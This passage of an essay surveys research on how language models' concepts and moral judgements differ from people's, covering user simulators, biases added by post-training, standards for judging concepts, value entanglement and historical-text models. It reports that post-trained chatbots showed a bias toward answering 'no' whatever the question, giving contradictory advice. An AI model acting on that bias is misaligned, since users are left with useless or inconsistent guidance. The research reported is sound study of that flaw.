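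Liu and colleagues' second experiment complicates this argument. They showed models 47 choices and asked how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular item. For instance, choosing one sweet over two others is better evidence of liking it than taking the only sweet on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though they often don't do so themselves. An assistant that makes this assumption may understand a user about as well as a human stranger would, but both could be wrong about the pension.

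Liu and colleagues propose training one model to behave as people expect an assistant to behave, and a separate model to reproduce what people actually do, including their mistakes. Experiments on chatbot training suggest that the second kind of model can improve the first. Developers often train assistants on conversations with a simulated user, which is usually another chatbot playing a role. Real users leave things out and change their minds. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) notes that chatbots playing users are too cooperative and orderly, because their developers trained them to be assistants.

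In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a role-playing chatbot beat the original version 51% of the time, no better than chance, while the one trained with a model of real users' messages beat it 58% of the time. On a separate benchmark, the latter's gains over the chatbot-trained assistant were largest in creative writing and role play, and there was no clear difference in mathematics or coding.

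These gains are modest, and the assistants had only three billion parameters. Still, they did not have to make human mistakes to benefit from a simulator that made them. This is probably the best evidence that developers can keep human errors in one model and out of another.

### Biases that post-training adds

So far, post-training has mostly made models more rational than people, but it can also make them more biased than people. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to four post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to 285 people from a representative US sample. People often show *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing even when action would help more people, and the models showed it more strongly than the human participants did.

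Most of the models also tended to answer "no" regardless of the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" whether it is asked if the person should leave the call to help or if they should stay on it. The human participants did not share this bias.

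To find the source, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases, while the base model and Centaur showed neither. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) quotes Maier's conclusion that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot had introduced the biases. Raters who see one answer at a time would be unlikely to notice that a model gives the opposite advice when someone rewords the question.

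Models also exaggerate human tendencies outside moral advice. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that all the models it tested distorted probabilities more than people did in a gambling task. Ye and colleagues found that leading models greatly exaggerate the effects of psychology experiments. One reason is that simulated participants' responses vary too little. If a change of wording raises people's ratings by 5 points, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the effect size is 5/20, or 0.25. If a model reproduces the 5-point increase, but its simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 4, the effect size becomes 5/4, or 1.25. A researcher who relied on the simulation might recruit far too few participants to detect the real effect.

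Chiron's training included simulated groups whose averages and spreads matched published results. Its estimates of effect sizes in experiments outside its training data were off by 0.22 on average, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general-purpose models.

### Is it progress to lose a bias?

Human biases disappear from models unevenly. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, fell sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. The newer models' choices also became less random. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that, across several model families, larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while advanced models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

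The second change seems like an improvement, because someone who asks an assistant for the probability of an illness wants the right number, not a human error. Preferences are harder to judge. A person who turns down a gamble with a higher expected value may be making a mistake, or may not want to risk money needed for rent.

Dentella and colleagues doubt that removing biases is generally progress. They argue that many biases are shortcuts that work well in ordinary circumstances, and that a model without them would not be neutral. For example, if a self-driving car stays on course and hits three pedestrians when it could have turned and hit one, its inaction still reflects a moral choice. Someone has to decide which outcome is better before calling that inaction a bias and correcting it.

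This argument seems right about omission bias, because many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. It is much less persuasive about the tendency to answer "no", which can lead a model to tell someone both to stay on a call and to leave it, depending on how the question is worded. That advice is useless whatever the person owes their roommate, so developers can fix the problem without deciding whether the roommate or the call matters more.

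## By what standards can a difference be judged good or bad?

Most differences between models and people are harder to judge than the tendency to answer "no". Grouping whales with cows or playing a move no professional would consider could be a fault or an advantage, depending on the standard.

Philosophers face a similar problem with human concepts. In 2013, Alexis Burgess and David Plunkett gave the name *conceptual ethics* to the study of which concepts we ought to use. In *A Guided Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020) describe several ways in which a concept can be defective. It can work against moral or political values, hold back a science, make people reason badly, or have an incoherent or incomplete meaning. People who find such a defect can keep the concept as it is, improve it, replace it for some purposes, or abandon it. A developer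 who finds that a vision model represents lizards as similar to plants has much the same choices.

In *Gender and Race*, Haslanger (2000) says that someone who asks "What is X?" might be asking any of three questions: what people mean by the word, which real kind of thing (if any) it picks out, or what the concept is for and whether another would do the job better. If X is a whale, a sailor might answer the first by describing an enormous finned sea animal, and a zoologist might answer the second by identifying a branch of the mammals. Answering the third requires knowing what someone wants to do with whales.

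Haslanger's distinction suggests that we could judge a model by how well it matches people, matches the world, or serves a purpose. Researchers also judge models by their results, their logic and how easily people can understand them.

### Matching people

Fidelity to people is the right standard when a model is meant to predict people's reactions. A model of how patients respond to a survival rate is wrong if it predicts a more sensible response than they actually have. Ying and colleagues, who want tests of human-like AI to compare models with actual people, add a practical reason: people can more easily predict a partner that reasons as they do, so working with it takes less effort.

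But people can also be prejudiced. Suppose employers in some town tend to reject applicants with foreign-sounding names, and a company trains a model on their decisions. The more faithfully the model reproduces those decisions, the more unfair its shortlists will be. Ying and colleagues want to keep harmful racial and gender prejudices out of models, but they point out that other biases can help people make decisions. Fidelity doesn't separate the harmful prejudices from the useful shortcuts, because people have both.

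### Matching the world

Some divisions seem to exist whatever anyone thinks of them. For example, whales are more closely related to cows than to sharks, so someone who knows that cows breathe air and feed their young on milk can guess that whales do too. People's beliefs about whales don't affect whether this guess is right. Philosophers say that concepts that follow such divisions "carve nature at its joints". *Normative standards and the epistemology of conceptual ethics* (McPherson and Plunkett, 2024) cites Ted Sider as someone who gives this idea a central role.

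However, truth alone gives too little guidance. Haslanger points out that truths are easy to collect, and that a jumble of true statements about a room is not a theory of anything. It is true that whales and cows are mammals, and also true that whales and sharks live in the sea. Sider would presumably reply that the first fact reflects a deeper division. But McPherson and Plunkett note that we arguably can't find out which divisions are deepest by experiment or by analysing concepts. This matters little in zoology, where common ancestry predicts so much else about an animal, but it matters more for concepts such as "rude" or "supportive", where nobody has found anything comparable.

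### Getting the right results

Results are often easier to check than either of these, and Cheung's argument for non-human representations relied on them.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, make a related argument about testing language models, though they take no position on whether developers should make models human-like. They call it *mechanistic chauvinism* to assume that a model lacks a real ability if it succeeds by a different method from people's. For example, if a model learns to add by a method no person would use, and the method works for new numbers as well as familiar ones, they think we should accept that the model can add.

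Millière and Rathkopf don't think high scores are enough to show competence. A million-entry lookup table with the answer to every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 would get full marks on any test in that range but couldn't do 1,000 + 1. They therefore tie competence to how general and flexible a method is, which researchers can investigate by testing new cases and looking inside the model.

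Concluding that a successful model works as people do is also a mistake, which *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls the *ascription fallacy*. The paper mainly criticises the excitement about Centaur, the Llama model that Binz and colleagues tested on psychology experiments. Centaur's accuracy shows at most that it can imitate people's behaviour on many tasks that researchers can put into words. This is compatible with Millière and Rathkopf's view, because a model can be competent without resembling a person internally.

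A failure can mislead researchers too. In one comparison, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But this apparent difference came from an unfair test, in which only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the mistake of assuming that a model lacks an ability when something else may have caused its failure.

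Other cases are less clear. Some language models did well at letter-pattern puzzles but got worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting, which the models did badly without extra tools. This could be right, but a defender could excuse almost any failure this way. The excuse is much more convincing if the model succeeds once someone removes the obstacle, as happened in Lampinen's experiment.

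The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this bias against models with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial". It warns equally against being too quick to read human tendencies into a model's output.

One could argue for measuring models against people because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but they object to making resemblance to people a condition of competence. If "understanding" requires neurons by definition, no computer can understand anything, and there is no point in running an experiment to find out.

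The bigger weakness of judging by results is that someone has to choose the task. A model that talks pensioners out of their savings may be very good at the task its owner chose.

### Obeying logic and probability

Logic and probability theory provide rules that don't depend on anyone's approval. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. They should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend £1.20 and get back £1 whether or not it rains.

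*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this kind of standard to models. It scores them from 0 to 1 and takes marks off for human biases, including belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, the argument "Everything living in the sea is a fish, whales live in the sea, so whales are fish" is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. People who know that whales are mammals may still reject it, and a model that correctly calls it valid would differ from them.

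Some biases on the list are less clearly faults in a model. The benchmark also tests for the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others, but a model that rates itself less prone to belief bias than the average person may be correct.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people ought to follow these rules. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) summarises this dispute, known as the Great Rationality Debate. Herbert Simon attributed many departures from the rules to people's limited memory, attention and time. A shortcut may be the best that someone with those limits can do. Models have different limits, so a shortcut that is sensible for a person may be pointless for a model.

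Consistency also rules out very few concepts. Someone who is certain that the Moon is made of cheese can be perfectly consistent, and so can a model that sorts emeralds by whether they are "grue".

Reasoning well and matching people don't always conflict. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tests separately whether language models judge causes and effects as people do and whether they reason normatively, which it measures by fitting small formal models of cause and effect to their answers. When the language models reasoned step by step, the less human-like ones moved closer to people, up to a rank correlation of about 0.85, and the formal models fitted their answers better. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions about gambles, by contrast, followed expected value much more closely than people's choices do. Better reasoning probably makes a model more human-like only on subjects that people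 reason about fairly well.

### Making sense to the people affected

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of a pattern across 300 variables that has no name. Even if the pattern predicts missed payments better than a human loan officer could, the applicant can't check it for mistakes, argue against it or find out what to change. This seems to be the strongest reason for wanting models to use concepts that people can understand.

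Familiar concepts are a poor way to meet this demand in some areas. People can check a weather forecast the next day, and few would accept a much less accurate one so that it could be made with concepts they already know. Ying and colleagues agree that weather forecasting doesn't need human-like AI. A rule against unfamiliar concepts would also have excluded the ideas that chess grandmasters partly learned from AlphaZero.

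Familiar words can also make people think they understand a model when they don't. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a model's concept of "sentiment" may differ from a person's in ways that another person's concept would not. If a company tells a customer that it rejected their complaint for "negative sentiment", the explanation will sound clear but could be misleading. People therefore need to know what the model is responding to.

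The audience also matters. A cardiologist may understand a pattern in a heart trace that means nothing to the patient who has to decide about surgery.

### What is the concept for?

Haslanger is mainly interested in what concepts are for. She wants concepts of gender and race that help people fight injustice, and she proposes to define women partly by their subordinate position in society. She doesn't claim that this is what most people mean by "woman", or that it is the only acceptable definition. Under this definition, someone who isn't in a subordinate position wouldn't count as a woman. That may be acceptable in a theory of injustice, but the definition would be useless to a hospital deciding whom to invite for cervical screening.

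A purpose can also determine which of the other standards to apply, as when developers choose between building a simulator and an assistant. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of "chance", an everyday concept, and "probability measure", a rigorous one that suits statisticians' needs. A statistician who replaces "chance" with "probability measure" doesn't have to show that ordinary speakers were mistaken.

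It helps to state the purpose in advance. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) judges definitions of "AI safety" by whether they explain why typical research in the field belongs together and whether they help reduce harm from AI. Readers who dislike the resulting definition can see which criterion they disagree with.

*Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that choosing a fairness metric is partly deciding what fairness should mean. The same seems true of similarity scores. The whale example's score was negative under one standard correlation and positive under another, so a researcher who picks one of them is also deciding which differences count.

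Purposes can be bad, so Haslanger asks whether ours are legitimate. McPherson and Plunkett show how quickly this leads back to ordinary moral argument. Suppose we have to choose between two definitions of "torture", one of which requires more severe treatment than the other. A government that wants to interrogate prisoners harshly would find the more demanding definition convenient. To decide whether we should use it, we have to ask what rights prisoners have and how institutions should protect them. Philosophers already ask much the same questions about torture itself.

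McPherson and Plunkett also ask how we could justify the standards we use to judge concepts. Some choices are absurd, such as redefining "electron" in physics to mean breath mints. But using our own standards to assess those same standards seems circular. McPherson and Plunkett are cautiously optimistic that we can trust our basic concepts to some degree, much as we trust our basic ways of forming beliefs. They also suspect that some facts about reasoners superior to us, such as a very advanced AI, could make the problem worse. Still, they think people can make progress on particular concepts without first solving this problem.

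### Who settles whether there is a correct answer?

Ying and colleagues propose a simpler rule for sorting differences. They separate tasks that have a standard of correctness, such as proving theorems or predicting protein structures, from tasks that don't, such as judging humour or whether an act is morally permissible. Where there is no correct answer, they want models to match the spread of human answers. If 70% of people find a joke funny, a model of those people should also reflect the 30% who don't. Where there is a correct answer, copying human errors may be counterproductive.

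This rule is sensible, but someone has to decide which tasks have correct answers. All nine AI tests that Ying and colleagues re-examined had one official answer per question, including the questions about morality and dark humour, so the people who built the tests had in effect already decided. Ying and colleagues think a single right answer is the wrong standard for questions like these.

We can't judge whether a difference is good or bad by checking whether people agree about it. Galileo and the Pope disagreed about whether the Earth moves, though the question had a correct answer. A whole ship's crew might also agree that a whale is a fish and be wrong.

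The topic doesn't determine which standard applies either. Ying and colleagues discuss "The Dress", a photograph that became famous because people confidently saw different colours in it. Anyone with the dress in front of them can check what colour it is, and there is a correct answer. But we can only find out what colour it looks in the photograph by asking people. For the same picture, a model might need to give one answer to the first question and a spread of answers to the second.

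People sometimes give different answers only because a question is badly worded and they interpret it differently. A model that matched this spread of answers would be copying a flaw in the questionnaire. Moral questions are harder still, because philosophers disagree about whether they have correct answers, and nobody can apply the rule to them without taking a side in that disagreement.

Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, instead sort differences by what researchers should do about them:

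- Developers should close some gaps, for instance where a model that supports doctors departs from the medical evidence or from institutional standards.
- Scientists can study others. A model has no emotions or fatigue, so it could help show which patterns in human reasoning appear without them.
- Others limit what anyone should conclude. If a model has a poor grasp of cause and effect, researchers shouldn't use it to learn how people behave where causes matter.

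Zhang and colleagues recommend finding the source of a gap before trying to fix it. Researchers can change the model's prompt, role and objectives to see whether the gap changes too. If it does, the cause is probably the setup; otherwise, it is more likely to be the model's representations or design. If a diagnostic model does worse for one group of patients whatever its instructions, filtering its answers might make the problem harder to see without removing it.

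This is useful advice, but the categories overlap. A model's lack of fatigue is interesting to a psychologist and also convenient for a hospital at night. The framework also has no category for differences worth keeping, so it is hard to place a model that catches illnesses doctors miss, or AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas about chess. This may be because much of the framework concerns models that stand in for people, where a difference is informative at best.

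### Where the standards disagree

The standards can diverge widely. In the whale example, the model put the whale near the cow, while the lay group put it near the shark.

| Standard | Is the model's grouping better? |
|---|---|
| Fidelity to people | No if the people are the lay group, yes if they are zoologists |
| Truth | Yes, if ancestry is the division that matters |
| Success at the task | Yes for guessing how the animal breathes, no for guessing where it lives |
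| Logic and probability | No verdict |
| Understandability | No at first, though a sentence about lungs and milk would explain it |
| Fitness for purpose | It depends on the purpose |

Logic can't show which set of distances is better, because both are consistent. For three points in ordinary space, no distance can be greater than the other two combined. The largest distance is 0.9 in both sets, and the other two add up to 1.0 for the lay group and 1.1 for the model.

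Ying and colleagues' rule helps a little. Whether a whale is a mammal has a correct answer, so the model should give it even if the lay group wouldn't. But as Goodman argued, there is no correct answer to how similar a whale and a shark are in general.

Much of the conflict comes from using one fixed distance for every purpose. Born and colleagues' vision model changed its similarities to suit the context, and a model that did the same with animals could serve both the zoologist and the sailor. The standards would still conflict over which grouping the model should use when it has no context.

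### When bad deeds look like bad grammar

The standards agree much more closely about a fault that *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found in several language models. These models partly confuse the way a deed is good with the way a sentence is good, which people know are different.

The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. They made four versions of each, 68 in all, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. One group of people rated how grammatical the sentences were, and another rated how moral the actions were. Each sentence had an average of 41 raters in the final data. The two ratings had a correlation of only 0.05, so people hardly let the content affect their judgement of the grammar.

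For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence is grammatical. It rated the grammar of a sentence about using retirement savings to fund clean water at 9.29.

In a second set of 68 sentences, the researchers kept the 17 actions but added an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on someone's wrist. They asked the models to rate the object's economic value. The table shows how closely two models' ratings followed morality and how closely they followed what the models were asked to rate.

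| Model and rating | Correlation with people's moral ratings | Correlation with the right standard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, morality | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, grammar | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, price | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, morality | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, grammar | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, price | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Qwen's grammar and price ratings partly reflected moral judgments, but its moral ratings were excellent and had almost nothing to do with grammar. Morality's influence on other ratings was weaker in closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying numbers. The large closed models did not show it in their answers, and GPT-5.4 nano, a small one, showed it in its price ratings but not in its grammar ratings.

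Models might rate both descriptions of terrible acts and ungrammatical sentences low only because both are rare in training text. To test this, Cho and colleagues made a set of sentences whose predictability for Qwen was about the same at each level of grammaticality. The correlation was still 0.40. They suspect the confusion comes from the many uses of words like "good". It also appeared in the internal activity of base models, so post-training can't be the only cause.

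To repair the confusion, the researchers first located morality inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity over 48 sentences about good deeds and subtracted the average over 48 sentences about bad ones. The difference gives a direction, *v*, in the model's internal space. If *v* has length 1 and *x* is the activity at some point in the model, then *v · x* is the amount of *x* that lies along the moral direction. Removing it once gives

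x − (v · x)v.

In the researchers' checks, this did not work reliably, so they subtracted it twice:

x − 2(v · x)v.

Subtracting the moral part of the activity twice reverses it and leaves the rest unchanged. Doing this in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B moved the model's grammar ratings closer to people's. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. This is slightly surprising, since we might expect a reversed moral signal to make bad deeds look *more* grammatical. Perhaps the reversed signal cancels moral information that reaches the answer by other routes.

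Using the repair while Qwen was judging morality also lowered the correlation with people's moral ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. A developer would therefore want to switch the repair on only when the model is judging something else.

The model's confusion of grammar with content is hard to defend by any standard. People don't share it, grammar doesn't depend on what a sentence is about, and the model does worse at the task. The researchers' prompt defined the scale by correct syntax, so lowering a rating because of content is also inconsistent with the prompt. A student who lost grammar marks because their well-written essay was about a massacre would be baffled, and the marks would be of no use to their teacher.

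The price ratings are harder to judge because Cho and colleagues compared them with retail prices and did not ask people what the objects were worth. People might well pay less for a watch they associate with a crime, so a model that gives it a lower price could be reflecting a real human tendency. An insurer would still want the retail price, but an auctioneer would want to know what bidders will pay.

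## Can a model's moral concepts be better than people's?

Nobody can look up whether an act is cruel the way an insurer can look up the retail price of a watch, and philosophers disagree about what would make the answer correct. Their theories lead to quite different conclusions about a model that sorts cruel and kind acts differently from people.

Suppose most people in some country see keeping a hen in a small cage for life as similar to growing wheat, because both produce food, and as quite unlike kicking a dog. A model represents caging the hen as similar to kicking the dog. This disagreement resembles the one about the whale, except that zoologists can check which animals share a recent ancestor, and it is much less clear what anyone should check about the hen.

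### The hen and the dog

*Moral realists* think that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If they are right, caging the hen could be cruel even though nearly everyone in the country disagrees, just as whales were mammals when sailors called them fish. The model could be right and the people wrong, or the reverse, and realism alone doesn't provide a way to tell which.

Some philosophers look for the standard in reason. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Michael Smith (1989) proposes that an act is right if we would want to do it after deliberating according to valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that relieving someone's pain when you can is desirable, at least when nothing weighs against it. If this principle is valid, anyone who reasons well should accept it, and a model that reasons better than people might apply it more reliably, though the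 principle leaves open whether "someone" includes a hen. If no such principle is valid, Smith accepts that all claims about what is right are strictly false, and neither grouping of the hen is more correct than the other. He adds that we might then revise our idea of rightness instead of giving it up.

On *response-dependent* views, the fact that suitable judges would disapprove of an act makes it wrong, rather than being evidence that it already was. Whether the model's moral concepts can be better than the public's then depends largely on who the judges are. If they are the people of this country as they are now, the model is mistaken by definition wherever it disagrees with them. If they are people who have spent a week in the hen shed, the model may agree with them more than the public does.

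*Relativists* think that a moral judgement can be correct only relative to the outlook of some person or group. If they are right, the model differs from the country's meat-eaters by one amount and from its vegans by another, so there is no single gap to measure. On a simple version of this view, "caging hens is wrong" works rather like "I live in Leeds", which can be true when one person says it and false when another does. An obvious objection is that two people arguing about hens seem to contradict each other, whereas someone who says "I live in Leeds" doesn't contradict someone else who says "I don't live in Leeds".

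Smith has a related worry. It would be absurd for a citizen of Leningrad to disapprove of a Berliner for preferring Berlin, because the Berliner isn't making a mistake. Smith argues that if caring about justice were arbitrary in the same way, we could dislike people who don't care about it but couldn't sensibly disapprove of them. By the same reasoning, a developer could retrain a model whose moral outlook she disliked, but she could call the change a correction only by the standards of somebody's outlook.

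### A model that agrees with its time

The simplest response-dependent view makes the majority of actual people the judges, but majorities have approved of terrible things. In much of the eighteenth-century world, most people with any say in the matter accepted slavery. A developer who matched a model to their judgements would have preserved that acceptance and treated a model as faulty if it condemned slavery.

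Several research groups have shown how this could happen by training models only on old text. Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, was trained on English text published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had it complete sentences about moral questions. In its completions, spanking a misbehaving child was "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

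The prejudices appear only with some prompts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced the stock antisemitic figure of a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one produced what looked like a sober demographic analysis, with invented figures that contradicted each other. But given a neutral opening for a Warsaw news item, the larger model continued with a birth notice. A developer who tested only neutral prompts could easily miss the problem.

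None of these experiments deals directly with slavery, and Talkie's training text includes decades of writing from after its abolition in the United States. But research on older newspapers suggests how a model might absorb an acceptance of slavery from text that doesn't explicitly defend it. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (Cordell, 2025) compares the use of "slave" and "servant" in nineteenth-century American newspapers. "Slave" tended to appear in legal and political debate, while "servant" was more often a euphemism that fitted enslaved people into the sentimental domestic stories told by defenders of slavery. A model trained on such newspapers might represent an enslaved cook as similar to a paid one. It would have learned the usage of the time accurately, but this grouping would hide the most important difference between the two cooks.

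Old text is also an imperfect guide to what people believed. *Chronologic* (2026) points out that the written record is a biased sample, and that a model of texts may not capture what their writers thought. Yakura and colleagues warn that Talkie's answers don't establish what people thought in 1930. The record also contains dissent. As Cordell notes, free Black Americans and white abolitionists attacked slavery in newspapers, first-hand accounts and fiction. A model trained on all of this could use that dissent to reach a better judgement, but a developer who then fitted the model to majority opinion might remove what it had learned from the dissenters.

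A model that preserves a past error can still be useful to people who know what it is. The Polish researchers argue that suppressing the antisemitic output would make their models less valuable to historians. Yakura and colleagues asked 240 people in Britain and the United States to predict the moral judgements of either Talkie or a current model, GPT-5.5. Beforehand, both groups thought that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. Among those who used Talkie, the average rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, and the perceived moral decline disappeared. With GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The models also differed in style and ability, so the difference in dates may not explain the whole effect.

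### Does later mean better?

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply the argument from past error to current models. Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences, which presumably include moral mistakes nobody has noticed yet. Chatbots also influence what people believe, so they might reinforce these mistakes and make them harder to correct. *ProgressGym* calls this *lock-in* and proposes that models should learn how moral views have changed, with the abolition of slavery as an example of progress, and try to anticipate the next change.

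To make this testable, the researchers adapted Llama 3 models to text from each of nine centuries, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They used thousands of questions to summarise each model's values as 19 numbers. One of their tests rewards a system for resembling the values of later centuries. If *s<sub>k</sub>* is the system's similarity to century *k*, its score at each step is

score = Σ<sub>m</sub> max<sub>k≥m</sub> s<sub>k</sub>.

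For each century *m*, the formula takes the system's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up these values. With three centuries, a system whose similarities are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. One whose similarities are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 scores 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0, because its similarity to the last century counts three times.

Reversing the order of the centuries would swap the two systems' scores. The formula gives a higher score to a system that is ahead of its time, on the assumption that being ahead means being better. That assumption holds for abolition, but the formula would also reward a system for anticipating a century in which slavery spread. The historical models also don't purely reflect their periods, since each began as a Llama model trained on modern text. The test is a sensible way to measure whether a system can predict moral change,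 but calling that change progress requires a standard other than which views came later.

### Judges with better information

Several philosophers have looked for a standard for moral judgment in how people would judge under better conditions. Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, proposed that a moral statement is about how any ideal observer would react. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list this observer's six traits. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them at once, has no stake in the outcome, is free of passion, judges consistently, and is normal in all other respects.

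Firth's observer would know exactly what happens in the hold of a slave ship, could imagine being any person in it, and would have no money in the voyage. It is hard to believe such an observer would approve. But Firth's list of traits doesn't include kindness, so a cold and curious observer could have the first five and feel nothing about the hold. The condemnation seems to depend on the sixth trait, being otherwise normal, and someone has to decide what counts as normal.

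Firth himself thought that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God". In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe objects that we can't know how such a being would react or see why its reactions should move us. Ben-Moshe prefers the *impartial spectator* of the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. People learn to see themselves through the eyes of others, then notice that these others are often misinformed or have something to gain. They start to imagine an informed bystander with nothing to gain.

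At first this bystander may still share the prejudices of its whole society. A slaveholder could settle disputes between slaveholders fairly without ever thinking of the slaves as parties. The bystander condemns slavery only after considering everyone it affects. Ben-Moshe thinks people can learn to do this through better information and sympathy, and gives the example of John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. People had often told Newton that Africans commonly sold their own children. He replied in 1788 that he had never heard of a single case. He also recalled sleeping in African towns in a house full of trade goods, with only a mat for a door, and thought nobody in his senses would expect such security in London.

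David Lewis's definition in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999) depends more on who is asking. (His essay and Michael Smith's share a title and come from the same 1989 symposium.) For Lewis, values are exactly the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that to value something, in Lewis's sense, is to want to want it. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. The ideal conditions are a kind of full acquaintance through imagination.

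A planter who approves of slavery may never have properly imagined a day as one of his own slaves. If imagining it would leave him with no wish to want slavery, then slavery isn't a value for him, whatever he currently thinks. But some planters might imagine the day perfectly and still want slavery. Nolan notes that who counts as "we" in Lewis's theory depends on how widely people share these dispositions, and may include only the speaker. In that case, slavery would be a value for the planters who still want it. Lewis denied that his theory makes values change whenever our dispositions do, but admitted that it comes "too close for comfort".

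In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls proposed a method for revising moral views that doesn't depend on a judge. We start with the moral judgements we feel sure of when we are calm and have nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. Where the judgements and principles conflict, we revise whichever seems less secure, and repeat this until they fit. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

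Suppose an eighteenth-century merchant is sure that it is wrong to imprison innocent people, and equally sure that planters may own slaves. He can make his beliefs consistent, and so reach an equilibrium, either by rejecting slavery or by deciding that the rule about innocent people applies only to Europeans. A wider version of the method would also require him to consider rival principles and the arguments for them. He would then need a reason for leaving Africans out, and testimony like Newton's would undermine some of the usual reasons. This makes it harder to go on accepting slavery, but doesn't guarantee that everyone will stop.

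A model could be useful under any of these theories without being a moral authority. It might draw on more of the relevant facts than we do, or detect more of our inconsistencies. Producing moral judgements doesn't make a model one of Lewis's "us", but it might predict better than we can what we would value after full acquaintance. Such a model's judgements would differ from people's present ones because they matched those people would make under better conditions.

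### An adviser that uses your principles

Giubilini and Savulescu propose building something like Firth's observer as software. The user supplies the moral principles, and the adviser finds the facts and works out what follows. Someone who cares about animals might ask it which eggs to buy. It could also advise governments. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, even though they caused more illness and death. An adviser that applied the same principle to each disease would detect this inconsistency.

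Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, similarly want AI to help correct moral judgements that suffer from ignorance, confusion or bias. They use the allocation of kidneys for transplant as a test case.

Giubilini and Savulescu make their adviser relativist to respect the user's autonomy. Its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". It could have helped a slave-owning planter run his plantation more consistently with his principles. They suggest that the adviser could also ask users about their values and offer other moral considerations, which might have made the planter reconsider, but he could have ignored them all. The adviser would make people better by their own standards, but in the case of slavery those standards were wrong.

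### Someone has to choose where to start

All of these methods need a starting point. Somebody decides which judgements the merchant begins with, which traits the observer has, or who "we" are. If a company builds an ideal observer into a model, the company chooses the observer's traits, and it may present its choices as the verdict of an impartial judge.

Ben-Moshe replies that the theory assumes only what even a slaveholder thinks, that a judge should be impartial between two slaveholders. It leaves open who else the judge should consider. People widen the scope later, as they learn more and sympathise with more of those they had left out. This seems a fair reply to the charge of circularity. It is less reassuring about a model, because developers can't assume that training on more facts will widen a model's concern as Newton's experience widened his.

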